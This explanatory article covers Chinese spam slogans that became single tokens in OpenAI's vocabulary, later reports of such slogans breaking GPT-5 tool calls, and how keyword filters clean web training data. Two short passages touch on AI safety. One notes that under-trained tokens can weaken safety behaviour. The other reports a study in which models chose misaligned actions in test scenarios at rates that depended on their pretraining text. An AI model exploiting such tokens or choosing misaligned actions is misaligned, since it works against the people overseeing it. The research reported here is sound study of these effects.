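The results for explaining are harder to interpret. GPT-4o does 44.3 points worse on the polluted phrases, but GPT-4 Turbo also does worse, by 13.9 points, presumably because some of the phrases are obscure or mean little outside the advertisement they come from. If the phrases are equally hard for both models, about 30 points of GPT-4o's drop come from the tokens and the rest from the phrases.

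The o-series models, which reason at length before answering, do no better. A model can't work out a token's spelling by reasoning if it never learned the connection between them. GPT-4o still repeats more than half of the polluted tokens, so it probably saw at least some of them in training. Other researchers have found that under-trained tokens can also weaken a model's safety behaviour.

### Did the models train on the spam?

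These failures have two main explanations. OpenAI may have removed the spam after building the vocabulary, as with the Reddit usernames, or it may have left the spam in the pretraining text, as Zhang and colleagues suspect.

Given one polluted token, GPT models tend to answer with other polluted tokens. Zhang and colleagues infer that the models saw these tokens in training, since a model that had never seen them would have no way to connect them. As an example, they point to the spam-filled news page in mC4, where GPT-4o's polluted tokens follow one another in long runs. A model trained on many such pages would learn that one slogan follows another but learn little about what any of them means. However, this is a single page, and OpenAI may not have trained on it.

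People who try to make models recite their training text have not come across much Chinese spam, but this is at best weak evidence that GPT-4o did not train on a lot of it. The best-known attack of this kind dates from November 2023, six months before GPT-4o came out.

Anyone can examine the embeddings of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, which share GPT-4o's vocabulary. A September 2025 analysis measured the length of each embedding and found that about 936 tokens had very short ones, with lengths of around 2. Tokens absent from the training data should be in this group, and almost all of its members were reserved entries or bytes that never or hardly ever occur alone in text. The gambling and pornography tokens were not in the group. Some had lengths above 200, close to those of very common tokens such as "The", at 233.

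So training did change these embeddings, which counts against the idea that OpenAI removed every trace of the spam before it trained gpt-oss. But the slogans may still have been rare. Many developers use training methods that enlarge the updates for rarely used parameters, so a token might get a long embedding from relatively few appearances. An embedding's length also depends on how OpenAI applied weight decay, which it has not explained.

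The same analysis tested whether the models could identify 50 of the Chinese tokens, chosen because they had the longest embeddings. Each model got four attempts to translate a token and name its language. Anthropic's Claude 4, which has a different tokenizer, was right every time, so the phrases themselves were not too hard. Of the 49 tokens with published results, GPT-5 identified 18 on all four attempts and 19 on none. All five OpenAI models tested (GPT-5, its mini and nano versions, and the two sizes of gpt-oss) failed on the same 11 tokens.

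A correct translation is good evidence that the token appeared in the model's training data, but a wrong translation is only weak evidence that it didn't. If a slogan appeared a thousand times, always in lists of slogans, the model could learn to continue the list without learning to translate the slogan. Some of the tokens the model mistranslated may also be leftovers like "winbi". One of the tokens tested, 留下些什么吧 ("leave something"), is the end of a longer token, "leave something for the master".

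The tokens the models recognised tended to have more search hits on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. The rank correlation was 0.448, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two orderings are identical. GitHub has some spam, but it also hosts lists of phrases for content moderators to block. OpenAI could therefore have filtered out the spam pages thoroughly and still trained its models on the slogans in those lists. The correlation doesn't establish this, because a phrase that is common on GitHub is probably common elsewhere too.

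GPT-5 and gpt-oss were trained on at least some of the polluted tokens, which rules out the strict form of the first explanation for these models. How many times the tokens appeared in their training is unknown, and the results fit a filter that removed 95 percent of the spam about as well as they fit no filter. GPT-4o may have been trained on different text, so these tests are only indirect evidence about it.

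Because gpt-oss has open weights, a tester could also bypass the tokenizer and give the model the same slogan twice, once as its single token and once as separate characters. If the model explains the slogan correctly only when given the characters, it learned the phrase from text that the tokenizer had split differently, or worked it out from the parts. If it fails both times, the phrase itself is unfamiliar to the model.

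### Gambling slogans in tool calls

Until 2026 a user had to type a polluted token to see anything go wrong. Then developers began to report that OpenAI's models were producing gambling slogans unprompted, usually when they were supposed to make a tool call. A tool call is a short piece of structured text that tells other software to do something, such as edit a file or update a record.

*Gpt-5.2 is not following the specified response format, and includes weird tokens* describes a developer's telephone assistant, which apparently serves medical practices. On January 23, GPT-5.2 wrote a valid command to save a caller's telephone number but added 乐盈, a stray Chinese phrase. Other stray text included 开元棋牌, the name of a gambling platform, and fragments of Thai, Armenian and Georgian. When the developer used GPT-5.2 to grade the calls, the stray text also disrupted the grader, which filled its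 answer with an apparently endless run of control characters.

Other reports followed on OpenAI's developer forum:

- Ryan_Rosztoczy1, in *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*, found slogans in messages and in a source file while using Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Another user posted a log from February 20 in which GPT-5.3-Codex did the same thing in the middle of a Japanese conversation.
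- In *Is ChatGPT hacked?*, GPT-5.2-Chat answered with a list of lottery sites and then repeated the name of a tool until the user restarted the server, running up charges all the while.
- In *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls*, GPT-5.4 produced slogans in place of updates to an insurance record. The tools did not run, and a second company said that the fault was affecting its clients.

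The slogans tend to appear at one point in a tool call. According to OpenAI's documentation of its "harmony" format, gpt-oss writes the name of the tool, then a special marker token that introduces the data type, then the data type, usually "json". In the forum reports, a gambling slogan appears between the tool's name and "json". If the newer models use a similar format, the slogan has replaced the marker, and the receiving software no longer recognises the call. That would explain why the tools did not run and users saw the raw text.

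The polluted vocabulary is clearly part of the cause, since it contains whole slogans that the model can output as single tokens. Two items in the GPT-5.2-Chat output, 东臣 and 平台总代理 ("general agent for the platform"), are single tokens in the list used for the recognition test. None of the five OpenAI models could identify 东臣 in that test, yet GPT-5.2-Chat produced it. The developer who suspected hacking found no sign of unauthorised access, and the vocabulary can explain the output without an intruder.

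But the vocabulary can't be the whole cause. GPT-4.1 uses the same vocabulary, and the developer of the telephone assistant never saw the fault with that model. The user who posted the GPT-5.3-Codex log tried the same task with the previous Codex model and got no Chinese. Something about the newer models, or the software that runs them, must make the slogans appear.

Users have found a few possible triggers. The GPT-5.3-Codex user saw Chinese only in long conversations. The GPT-5.2-Chat developer had set the tool-call limit to zero and turned off parallel calls, and could not reproduce the fault after removing both settings, though this may have been chance. If such a setting prevented the model from choosing the marker, the model would have to choose another token. It is harder to explain why that token so often comes from a lottery advertisement. Perhaps later training makes the model's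 usual wrong tokens at this point less likely, but doesn't affect the slogans because they almost never come up during that training.

OpenAI's support staff asked users on the forum for request numbers to investigate, but gave no cause there. The company has explained a similar fault in an earlier model, gpt-5-codex, which sometimes switched languages in the middle of a sentence. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team traced this to a bug in constrained sampling, a technique that restricts which tokens a model may choose so that its output fits a required format. The bug produced sequences of tokens unlike those the model had trained on. It affected less than 0.25 percent of sessions, and OpenAI was about to release a fix.

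That was in October 2025, before the gambling reports, so the same bug is unlikely to be the cause unless the fix failed or the fault returned. The symptoms also differ: the example in the Codex team's account switches from English to Korean but continues with sensible programming advice, while the slogans have nothing to do with the task. Even so, the earlier bug shows that a fault in the sampling software can change a model's language without any change in its training data.

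Unexplained Chinese in a model's output is best translated by a model with a different tokenizer. The GPT-5.2-Chat developer pasted the list of lottery sites into ChatGPT, which treated it as gibberish, but Google's Gemini translated it easily.

None of these reports mentions a GPT-6 model. In *Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese text*, a user describes slogans at the end of otherwise normal progress reports from scheduled tasks, but doesn't say which model wrote them. If GPT-6 uses the same vocabulary, it could output the same slogans.

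## Building and testing a keyword filter

Deedy Das, the investor who examined GPT-4o's Hindi and Bengali tokens, worked on Google's search team for three years. He thought OpenAI could have dealt with the Chinese spam without much trouble. He told MIT Technology Review that no single technique has to cover everything, and that even a simple one, such as automatically translating pages that contain certain keywords, could "get you 60% of the way there".

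Das gave no measurement to support the figure and did not say what it was 60 percent of. He probably meant recall, the share of spam pages that a filter catches. He suggested using keywords only to select pages, after which a person or program would still have to judge the translation. Many developers skip that step and delete every page that matches.

### Where the list comes from

The quickest way to get a list of forbidden words (a blocklist) is to borrow one. Google's C4 dataset used the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), the list was originally made to keep such words out of a search engine's autocompletions. If it includes a harmless word by mistake, a search user just has to finish typing the word, but C4's filter deletes any page that contains it.

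Borrowed lists of web addresses may cover very little gambling. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a filter based on a list of about 4.6 million addresses that was originally meant for universities. More than 4.5 million of them are adult sites and only 1,365 are online casinos. Such a list also wouldn't catch a casino's slogan on a hacked government site unless it blocked that site.

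Developers can also write their own list. *PanGu-α* (2021), which introduced a Chinese language model, describes a list of 724 sensitive words that the developers collected by hand. A language model can produce a much longer list. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to remove text related to biological weapons from a training set. They used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to search 15,231 scientific papers on the unwanted topics for technical terms that are rare in ordinary text. They then asked the model whether each term, taken alone, pointed to those topics. Finally, they counted how often each term occurred in these papers and in general biology papers, and kept the 6,178 terms that had at least 40 percent of their occurrences in the first group.

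The final check works for spam too:

```
spam share of a phrase = spam pages containing it ÷ all pages containing it
```

A phrase's score, the percentage of pages containing it that are spam, depends on how much of the sample is spam. If half the pages are spam, a phrase that is equally common on spam and ordinary pages scores 50 percent and seems useful. In a dataset with 2 percent spam, 98 percent of the pages containing that phrase would be ordinary.

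A keyword list can also come from the dataset that needs cleaning. In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) build on the earlier study of GPT-4o's tokens. They train a BPE tokenizer on a small sample of a dataset and count the resulting tokens. Phrases that spam repeats often become tokens, as slogans did in GPT-4o's vocabulary, and these tokens can serve as keywords. A detector like the one in the earlier study then sorts the tokens into spam categories. It agreed with human experts on 97.3 percent of a held-out set of tokens. In a test, a sample of 0.25 percent recovered 77 percent of the tokens that the full dataset produced, and ran 148 times faster.

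Unlike a fixed list, this method can find new slogans. Across 11 Chinese datasets, the audit found 106,671 polluted tokens, of which 96.4 percent appeared in only one dataset and just 252 appeared in eight or more. Because this count compares whole tokens, it exaggerates the differences between datasets, and sharing a list between them may work better than the figures suggest. For example, "watch online" in one vocabulary and "watch online free" in another count as unrelated tokens, although a search for the shorter phrase would find both.

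However, the kind of spam differs between datasets. In mC4, gambling makes up 23 percent of the long Chinese tokens and adult content 0.3 percent. In OSCAR, another multilingual web dataset, adult content makes up 76 percent and gambling 0.6 percent. (These shares leave out the short tokens that make up most ordinary Chinese, which is partly why they are so much higher than the 2.14 percent reported for all of mC4's Chinese text.) A list compiled from mC4 would miss most of the spam in OSCAR. Lists also become outdated as spam changes. In Common Crawl's Chinese pages, Zhang and colleagues found that gambling fell from 5.3 percent of long tokens in 2021 to 0.2 percent in 2026, while adult content rose from 25 to 69 percent.

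### Finding the words in the text

Once a dataset is tokenized, a filter can search it for the ID numbers of known spam tokens. This is very fast because it takes one lookup per token. Searching raw text for thousands of phrases is slower, but standard algorithms can find all of them in one pass, and the work is easy to split among many processors.

The same phrase can have several token numbers. Most tokenizers have different tokens for a word with and without a space in front, and may split the same word in capitals into several pieces. A longer token can also contain a shorter one, as "leave something for the master" contains 留下些什么吧 ("leave something") in GPT-4o's vocabulary. A filter that looks only for the shorter token's number misses every page on which the tokenizer used the longer one. Unless speed matters a great deal, it is safer to turn the numbers back into text and search that.

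A keyword filter can find matches inside unrelated words. A search for "ai" matches "said" and "rain" unless the program requires a word boundary on each side. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so the same check doesn't work there. The ordinary phrase 一次性交付 ("one-off delivery") contains 性交 ("sexual intercourse"), formed from the end of one word and the start of the next. A program that splits Chinese into words can prevent this error, but it may split a new slogan wrongly because the slogan is not in its dictionary. The filter can instead list only longer phrases, because four or five characters seldom come together by accident and gambling slogans are often that long.

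Spelling varies too. The lottery name 大发快三 becomes 大發快三 in traditional characters, so the developers of PanGu-α converted all their text to simplified characters. Spammers can also put spaces or symbols inside a slogan, or use the wide versions of Latin letters that Chinese keyboards produce. The following Python code removes these differences from both the page and the list before comparing them:

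```
import re, unicodedata
from opencc import OpenCC

simplify = OpenCC("t2s").convert

def normalise(text):
    text = unicodedata.normalize("NFKC", text)
    text = simplify(text).lower()
    return re.sub(r"[\W_]+", "", text)

def count_matches(page, phrases):
    text = normalise(page)
    counts = {p: text.count(normalise(p)) for p in phrases}
    return {p: n for p, n in counts.items() if n > 0}
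```

The last line of `normalise` deletes all spaces and punctuation. This works for Chinese, but in English it would run all the words together. Even in Chinese, it joins the end of one sentence to the start of the next, which is another reason to avoid two-character entries. The code doesn't handle slogans in which a spammer has swapped a character for one that sounds or looks similar, so those versions have to be added to the list separately.

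### How many matches to require

C4 removed any page that contained even one listed word. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the dataset without this rule and got 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens, compared with 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens with it. The rule therefore removed 7.6 percent of the pages but 21 percent of the tokens, because the removed pages were longer. They averaged about 1,400 tokens, while the remaining pages averaged about 430.

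Long pages have more chances to contain a listed word. Suppose that such words turn up at random in ordinary text, once in every 10,000 words. The chance that an innocent page matches is then:

| Page length | At least one match | At least two matches |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 words | 39% | 9% |

Requiring two matches helps a great deal here, but it helps less on real pages because words cluster by subject. A medical page that uses one anatomical term, for example, probably uses several.

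The developers of PanGu-α removed a page only if it contained more than three of their 724 words. *ChineseWebText* (2023) describes a rule that adjusts for length, removing a text if it has more than 0.5 sensitive words per line. The rule removed a company's three-line web page that ended with a row of links to betting sites. Two matches are enough to remove a page that short. If the same links appeared below a 200-line article, the page would probably pass, because the filter would need more than 100 matches to remove it.

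A rule based on density therefore works well on pages that are mostly spam, but badly on spam pasted around a real article. A rule that requires two different phrases misses a page that repeats a single slogan 67 times. It makes sense to count both different phrases and repeats, as the code above does.

### Removing sites, pages, lines or tokens

A match on one page can count against a whole site. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a filter that blocked a host if the share of its pages with forbidden expressions exceeded 0.005, presumably meaning one page in 200. For the names of dating sites, the limit was 0.001. The developers chose these limits by hand. They cared more about recall, so they accepted that the block list would include many harmless websites. This would be harsh on hacked sites, since a few hundred spam pages on a university's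 site could lead the filter to exclude everything else the university has published there.

Removing single lines discards less text than removing whole pages. It would work for the row of betting links on the company page, but the gambling brand 宝博体育 also appears in that page's prose, apparently in place of the company's own name. With only the links removed, the page would still attribute the company's innovation strategy to the gambling brand.

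The finest option is to filter tokens. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested it by trying to keep medical knowledge out of language models without harming their knowledge of biology. They compared deleting whole documents with two ways of handling individual tokens:

- In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens as context, but training ignores its attempts to predict them.
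- In removal, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it.

Both ways of filtering tokens harmed the models' ability in biology less than deleting documents did, for the same loss of medical ability. Among the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, one trained with token removal needed more than 7,000 times as much computation as an unfiltered model to predict medical text equally well. One trained with document filtering needed about 30 times as much.

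Cutting out only the spam around a news article seems ideal, since the article could stay, but a keyword filter would remove the listed slogans and leave the unlisted ones, along with the telephone numbers and scraps of advertising between them. Rathi and Radford did not use keywords. They trained a classifier that reads the text on both sides of each token, because whether "virus" belongs to medicine or to computer security depends on the words around it. They also wanted the classifier to mark a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter", and not only "catheter".

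If a slogan containing a polluted token were masked, the model would still learn something about the slogan from its appearance in the input, but wouldn't be trained to produce it. That might be the best outcome for a token that can't be removed from the vocabulary. Removing the slogan from the training data would leave the token under-trained. Nobody appears to have tried either method on spam.

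### Three filters compared

C4's filter and two recent ones each start with a list of words but use it differently. One of the recent filters targets knowledge related to biological weapons, and the other targets discussion of AI. Neither concerns spam, but their developers have published far more about building and testing them than most developers of spam filters have.

| | C4 | Biothreat filter | AI-discourse filter |
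|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2019 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Source of the list | Borrowed | Written by a language model | Written by hand |
| Number of terms | Several hundred | 6,178 | 685 |
| What counts as a match | One word | Two terms | One specific term, or a pair of terms |
| What happens next | Deletion | A classifier decides, or deletion | Deletion |
| Share of text that matched | 7.6% of pages | 8.42% of pages | 9.30% |

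In O'Brien and colleagues' biothreat filter, 91.58 percent of pages contain fewer than two listed terms and pass without further checks. The rest go to a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. This reduces the computation needed. The full pipeline used 0.83 percent as much computation as training the model, and about half of that was used to generate example documents for training the classifier.

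The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. The unfiltered model answered 43 percent of the harder multiple-choice questions about biothreat topics correctly, and the filtered ones 34 to 37 percent. In a version of the test that scored each answer without showing the model the alternatives, the unfiltered model got 36 percent and the filtered ones 24 to 27 percent, which is close to chance. Average scores on general tests hardly changed. The filtered models also resisted relearning the material during 10,000 steps of further training on biothreat text, though they could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt.

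The pretraining data for the main filtered models in these experiments was filtered with the list alone, which removed all of the 8.42 percent. The researchers also trained a model with the classifier added at every stage. Its average biothreat score was almost the same, at 30.5 percent against 29.9 percent for the list alone throughout. Its average general score was higher, at 57.4 against 55.5 percent, though a gap that small could be chance. This suggests that nearly all of the knowledge removal came from the list, and that the classifier mostly kept harmless pages from being removed.

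The classifier could have kept many more of the pages that the list flagged. With its threshold at 0.5, where a page seems as likely to be harmful as not, it removed only 0.94 percent of pretraining pages. By that standard, about eight of every nine flagged pages were harmless.

The AI-discourse filter comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which studies whether models behave worse because they are trained on so much text about AI behaving badly. Some terms, such as "HAL 9000" and "OpenAI", are enough on their own to remove a page. Others count only in pairs, so a page must contain both an entity such as "robot" and a negative word such as "kills". The two words can be far apart, so a long page about factory robots could match because a negative word appears in an unrelated sentence.

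They labelled 529 documents, 230 of which showed AI systems or other intelligent non-humans in conflict with people. They wanted a keyword list that would catch all 230 while removing less than 10 percent of the training data. The resulting list flagged 9.30 percent. "Transformer", one of the terms that remove a page at once, was among the 20 keywords that triggered the filter most often. The word can mean a type of neural network or a piece of electrical equipment.

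In test scenarios based on articles about AI safety, a model trained on the filtered text chose the misaligned action 31 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for a model trained on the unfiltered text. Adding invented stories about well-behaved AI to the unfiltered text reduced the figure to 9 percent. Tice and colleagues say their filter is probably unsuitable for production use, because they built it to answer a scientific question and accepted many false alarms.

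The researchers designed the list around the 230 examples, so catching all of them is weak evidence of the filter's recall on pages they had not seen. Even a filter that caught all of 230 new examples could still miss a little over 1 percent of spam pages.

### A worked example of recall and precision

Recall doesn't measure how many clean pages a filter deletes, so a developer also needs precision, the share of removed pages that were spam. In a hypothetical dataset of 100 million pages, 2 percent are spam. A broad keyword list catches 60 percent of the spam, as in Das's estimate, and wrongly matches 1 percent of clean pages. A narrow list, which leaves out the doubtful phrases, catches 55 percent of the spam and wrongly matches 0.1 percent of clean pages.

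| | Broad list | Narrow list |
|---|---|---|
| Spam pages removed | 1,200,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Clean pages removed | 980,000 | 98,000 |
| Precision | 55% | 92% |
| Spam pages left | 800,000 | 900,000 |
| Share of spam in what remains | 0.82% | 0.91% |

Because there are 49 clean pages for every spam page, even a false-alarm rate of 1 percent means that the filter removes almost as many clean pages as spam pages. The broad list removes 100,000 more spam pages than the narrow one, but it also removes 882,000 more clean pages, and the remaining text is hardly any cleaner.

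Precision also depends on how common spam is. If 20 percent of the pages were spam, the same broad list would have a precision of 94 percent, but the remaining text would be much worse, with 9 percent spam. A precision figure from one dataset therefore may not hold for another.

A test can overstate a keyword list's precision if unwanted documents are more common in the test set than on the web. On a set of scientific papers, the biothreat list had a recall of 98 percent and a precision of 58 percent. When O'Brien and colleagues added ordinary web pages, precision fell to 44 percent. Even then, more than a third of the documents in the test set were unwanted, a far larger share than on the web. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labeled about one in nine of the list's flagged pages harmful, which is probably closer to the list's real precision.

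### Measuring a filter on real data

Precision is easy to estimate by having people who know the language read a random sample of the pages the filter removed. With a sample of 200 pages, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points.

Recall is harder to measure because the missed spam is scattered among millions of pages that passed the filter. A random sample of 1,000 pages from the invented dataset would contain only about 20 spam pages. If the filter caught 12 of them, its true recall could be from about 39 to 78 percent. With 10,000 labelled pages, the range would narrow to about 53 to 67 percent, which is still too wide to tell the broad list from the narrow one. A recall figure is therefore hard to interpret without the number of spam pages used to estimate it.

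A tester can save labour by deliberately collecting spam pages, but if the search for them uses the same keywords as the filter, recall will look better than it is. The 98 percent recall of the biothreat list has a milder form of this problem, because the researchers built and tested the list with different papers from the same expert-made collection.

Reading a random sample can also miss a few bad entries that cause most of the wrongful removals. The RefinedWeb team ran its blocklist of 4.6 million web addresses on 832 million pages, matched 6.04 million, and inspected every address with more than 4,000 matches. Several were harmless, including pop-culture news sites and blogging platforms. Fewer than 100 wrong entries had accounted for a significant part of the removals. The same check works for keywords. Sorting the phrases by the number of pages they match, then reading some of the pages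 for each phrase at the top, takes an afternoon.

### Innocent phrases and the wrong pages

Spammers prefer phrases that look innocent, such as "green grass". In the 2026 audit, Zhang and colleagues found another, 老司机 ("old driver"), in most of the 11 datasets. It is slang for someone who knows where to find pornography, but it can also mean an experienced driver. Similarly, 威尼斯人 ("Venetian") can refer to a casino resort or to a person from Venice. Translating only the phrase would not help, because the English looks just as harmless. Das's suggestion to translate the page's content works better here, because the rest of the page usually makes the meaning clear.

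Some evidence about mistaken removals comes from C4. Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 pages that C4's keyword list had removed and sorted them by topic into 50 groups. Only 16 groups, containing 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

The errors affected some kinds of pages more than others. The researchers used a language model trained on tweets to estimate each page's dialect of English. The list had removed 42 percent of pages in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent in White-aligned English. It was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientations. In a sample of 50 removed pages, 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

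The dialect figures are uncertain because a program trained on tweets may misclassify any informal page, including some pornography, as one of these dialects. Dodge and colleagues also judged most of the removed pages that mentioned "gay" or "lesbian" to be offensive or sexual. But the difference between 42 and 6.2 percent is too large to dismiss, and they recommend against using blocklists to build web datasets.

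*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about four filters, including the C4 list. It reports that the list flags 76.8 percent of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. It also reports that human annotators would keep 88.5 percent of what the four filters flag. Both results depend heavily on how the researchers chose their sentences.

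The researchers took 102,727 English documents from a 2024 Common Crawl release and picked out sentences that mentioned a gender or a place of origin. They calculated each group's rates from only the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The C4 list therefore flagged 76.8 percent of the sentences about transgender people that at least one filter had flagged, not 76.8 percent of all sentences about transgender people.

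That percentage can differ between groups even if the list flags both at the same rate. Suppose there are 10,000 sentences about each group, and the C4 list flags 50 from each. If the other filters flag 15 more sentences about transgender people and 53 more about cisgender people, the list's shares are 50 out of 65 and 50 out of 103, or 77 and 49 percent. The C4 list may well be biased against transgender people, given the earlier findings about sexual orientation, but such percentages can't show by how much.

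The 88.5 percent figure comes from 500 sentences that two linguistics undergraduates labelled. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the filters disagreed with guardrails, the models that screen a chatbot's prompts and answers. Such sentences are more likely to be borderline than randomly chosen ones. The figure also covers all four filters together, so it isn't an error rate for the C4 list.

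The annotators were not looking for spam either. They recommended keeping an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad because removing it might leave sex workers unrepresented. Someone removing spam from a dataset would delete it at once, yet none of the four filters had flagged it. Lists of obscene words and classifiers for abusive language can remove a lot of legitimate text and still miss politely worded advertising.

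A list of gambling slogans would rarely match a page about gay marriage, but it could wrongly remove news about Macau's casinos, advice for people with gambling problems and the phrase lists that moderators share.

### Using the list to select pages for review

These objections apply mainly to lists that delete pages. A list can select pages for review instead, as in Das's suggestion and the biothreat filter. In the invented dataset, the broad list matches 2.18 million pages. Suppose a classifier reads only those, removes 95 percent of the spam among them and spares 90 percent of the clean pages:

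```
spam removed    = 1,200,000 × 0.95 = 1,140,000
clean removed   =   980,000 × 0.10 =    98,000
recall          = 1,140,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 57%
precision       = 1,140,000 ÷ 1,238,000 = 92%
```

This approach has the same precision as the narrow list and slightly better recall, and the classifier runs on only 2.2 percent of the pages. A developer can also safely add "old driver" and "green grass" to the list, because a match alone no longer removes a page.

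Review cannot catch spam that the list never matched, so the 40 percent that the broad list misses stays in the dataset. A classifier used for review may also have the same biases as the list. Stranisci and colleagues found that two of the three guardrail models they tested agreed moderately well with the C4 list. All three models flagged transgender mentions more often than cisgender ones, though again only among sentences that some filter had already flagged. A developer who adds a classifier should therefore test it on pages that the list wrongly matches, since its purpose is to keep those pages in the dataset.

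## The other steps of web-data cleaning

A keyword filter finds only the slogans on its list. The other steps of a cleaning pipeline don't need a list, so they can remove spam that nobody has seen before. But most of these steps are designed to remove clutter, gibberish and copies, so they remove spam only when it resembles one of these.

Four recent pipelines show how the steps work. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI cleaned the web text for an open English-language model. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) and *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also present pipelines for English. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), from the Chinese retailer JD.com, describes one that keeps both English and Chinese text. The pipelines build on older datasets: C4, RefinedWeb, Hugging Face's FineWeb (2024) and the academic project DCLM (DataComp for Language Models, 2024).

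Pipelines generally run the steps that need the least computation first. *Towards Next-Generation LLM Training* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a funnel in which light processing handles most of the data and large models handle only what is left. For Olmo 3, rules reduced 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion, and deduplication reduced those to 9.7 billion, about 4 percent of the original.

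### How much text each filter keeps

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied five filters to the same random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl.

| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| English only | 28.2% |
| Repetition rule | 45.3% |
| Stop-word rule | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb rules together | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.1% |

The RefinedWeb rules include the three filters above them and several similar ones. DCLM-Baseline adds deduplication and a quality classifier.

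If the first three filters worked independently, together they would keep 6.4 percent of the text. The full RefinedWeb set keeps twice that, so the filters must remove much of the same text. Most of the removed text is in other languages and may be good. Of the English text, the RefinedWeb rules keep about 46 percent and DCLM-Baseline about 7 percent. FLUX's rules kept 46 percent of the tokens that passed its language filter.

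A small sample understates how much deduplication removes, because two copies of a page are rarely both in the sample. The real DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion tokens from a pool of 240 trillion, or 1.6 percent.

### Text extraction

An extractor tries to return the main text of a web page without its menus and footers. FLUX's extractor, Apex, scores each region of the page on its ratio of text to HTML elements, the share of its text inside links, and its depth in the page's structure. An article has a lot of text and few links, unlike a menu, which is nearly all links.

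Gowtham and colleagues ran three extractors on 10,000 Common Crawl files and trained a small model on each one's output. The last column shows each model's average benchmark score.

| Extractor | English tokens | Hours | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resiliparse | 54.6 billion | 6.6 | 40.9% |
| Apex | 54.0 billion | 4.3 | 41.2% |
| Trafilatura | 35.5 billion | 47.3 | 43.3% |

Trafilatura took 11 times as long as Apex and kept a third less English text, but the model trained on its text was the best. Gowtham and colleagues still chose Apex and left the remaining clutter for later steps to remove. Olmo 3 and CuraWeb use Resiliparse, and JoyAI-LLM Flash uses Trafilatura.

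An extractor that measures links will probably discard a row of links to betting sites, since the row looks like a menu. But measuring links gives no basis for discarding slogans that a spammer has pasted into the article as plain text.

### Web-address blocklists

Next, FLUX rejects pages whose domain is on the same university blocklist that RefinedWeb used. It then searches each page's address for forbidden words. Some words get a page rejected wherever they appear in the address, others only if hyphens or dots set them off, and the least reliable ones only if the address contains two of them.

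These lists remove little. The percentages for FLUX's four address filters add up to 0.34 percent of tokens. Its raw counts don't agree with those percentages and give a much lower share. Li and colleagues combined public lists with their own rules and removed 5.5 percent of documents.

### Language identification

Most pipelines identify languages with fastText, a small, fast text classifier that assigns a page a score for each of 176 languages. FLUX keeps a page as English if its English score is at least 0.65, and CuraWeb keeps it if the score is above 0.5.

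The score can come from the whole page at once or from its separate lines. Gowtham and colleagues compared the two methods, using this formula for the second:

```
page score = sum of (line length × line's English score) ÷ total length
```

A page might have 400 bytes of English that score 0.80 and 600 bytes of French that score 0.10. The line method gives (320 + 60) ÷ 1,000 = 0.38, so FLUX would reject it. Scored as a whole, the page gets 0.70 and passes, although most of it is French. FLUX scores whole pages because this kept 7 percent more tokens and led to a slightly better model.

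This choice can let spam through. An English page with a block of Chinese slogans at the bottom can pass as English, which is one way Chinese spam can enter a nominally English dataset. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) lists a rule from the multilingual dataset MADLAD-400 that would help by flagging sentences whose language differs from the document's.

### Repetition and stop-word rules

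The usual repetition rules come from Gopher, a DeepMind language model from 2021. In FLUX's version, a page fails if more than 30 percent of its lines are duplicates, or if a single two-word phrase makes up more than 20 percent of its characters. Other limits apply to repeated sequences of five to ten words and are stricter for longer sequences.

Such rules would remove the spam-filled news page in mC4, which repeats the lottery name 大发快三 67 times, only if the page were short. The name has four characters, so the repeats take up 268. If a program splits the name into two words, the 20 percent limit removes the page only if it has fewer than 1,340 characters. If the repeats all follow one another, the 10 percent limit for ten-word sequences would remove pages of up to roughly 2,700 characters. Spam would also get through if it alternated between many slogans.

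Stop words are very common words with little meaning of their own. Mohri and colleagues tested a rule that requires at least two occurrences of "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" or "with". A bare list of search terms often fails this test, but an advertisement in full sentences passes. A lot of foreign text also passes, because two stray English words from the list in a footer are enough. The stop-word rule kept 50.4 percent of the sample and the English filter kept 28.2 percent, so at least 22 percent of the text passed the first and failed the second. FLUX also has a much stricter rule, which requires stop words to make up a fifth of the page.

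Such rules also remove good pages. One common rule rejects a page if too few of its words or characters are alphabetic. It is meant to catch garbled text, but it also rejects pages full of formulas. Li and colleagues lowered the alphabetic minimum from 80 to 26 percent, allowed almost four times as many symbols per word, and dropped five rules, apparently including the stop-word rule. They also exempted pages on mathematics, science and code from the rules. These changes raised the share of documents kept from 32.6 to 87.3 percent.

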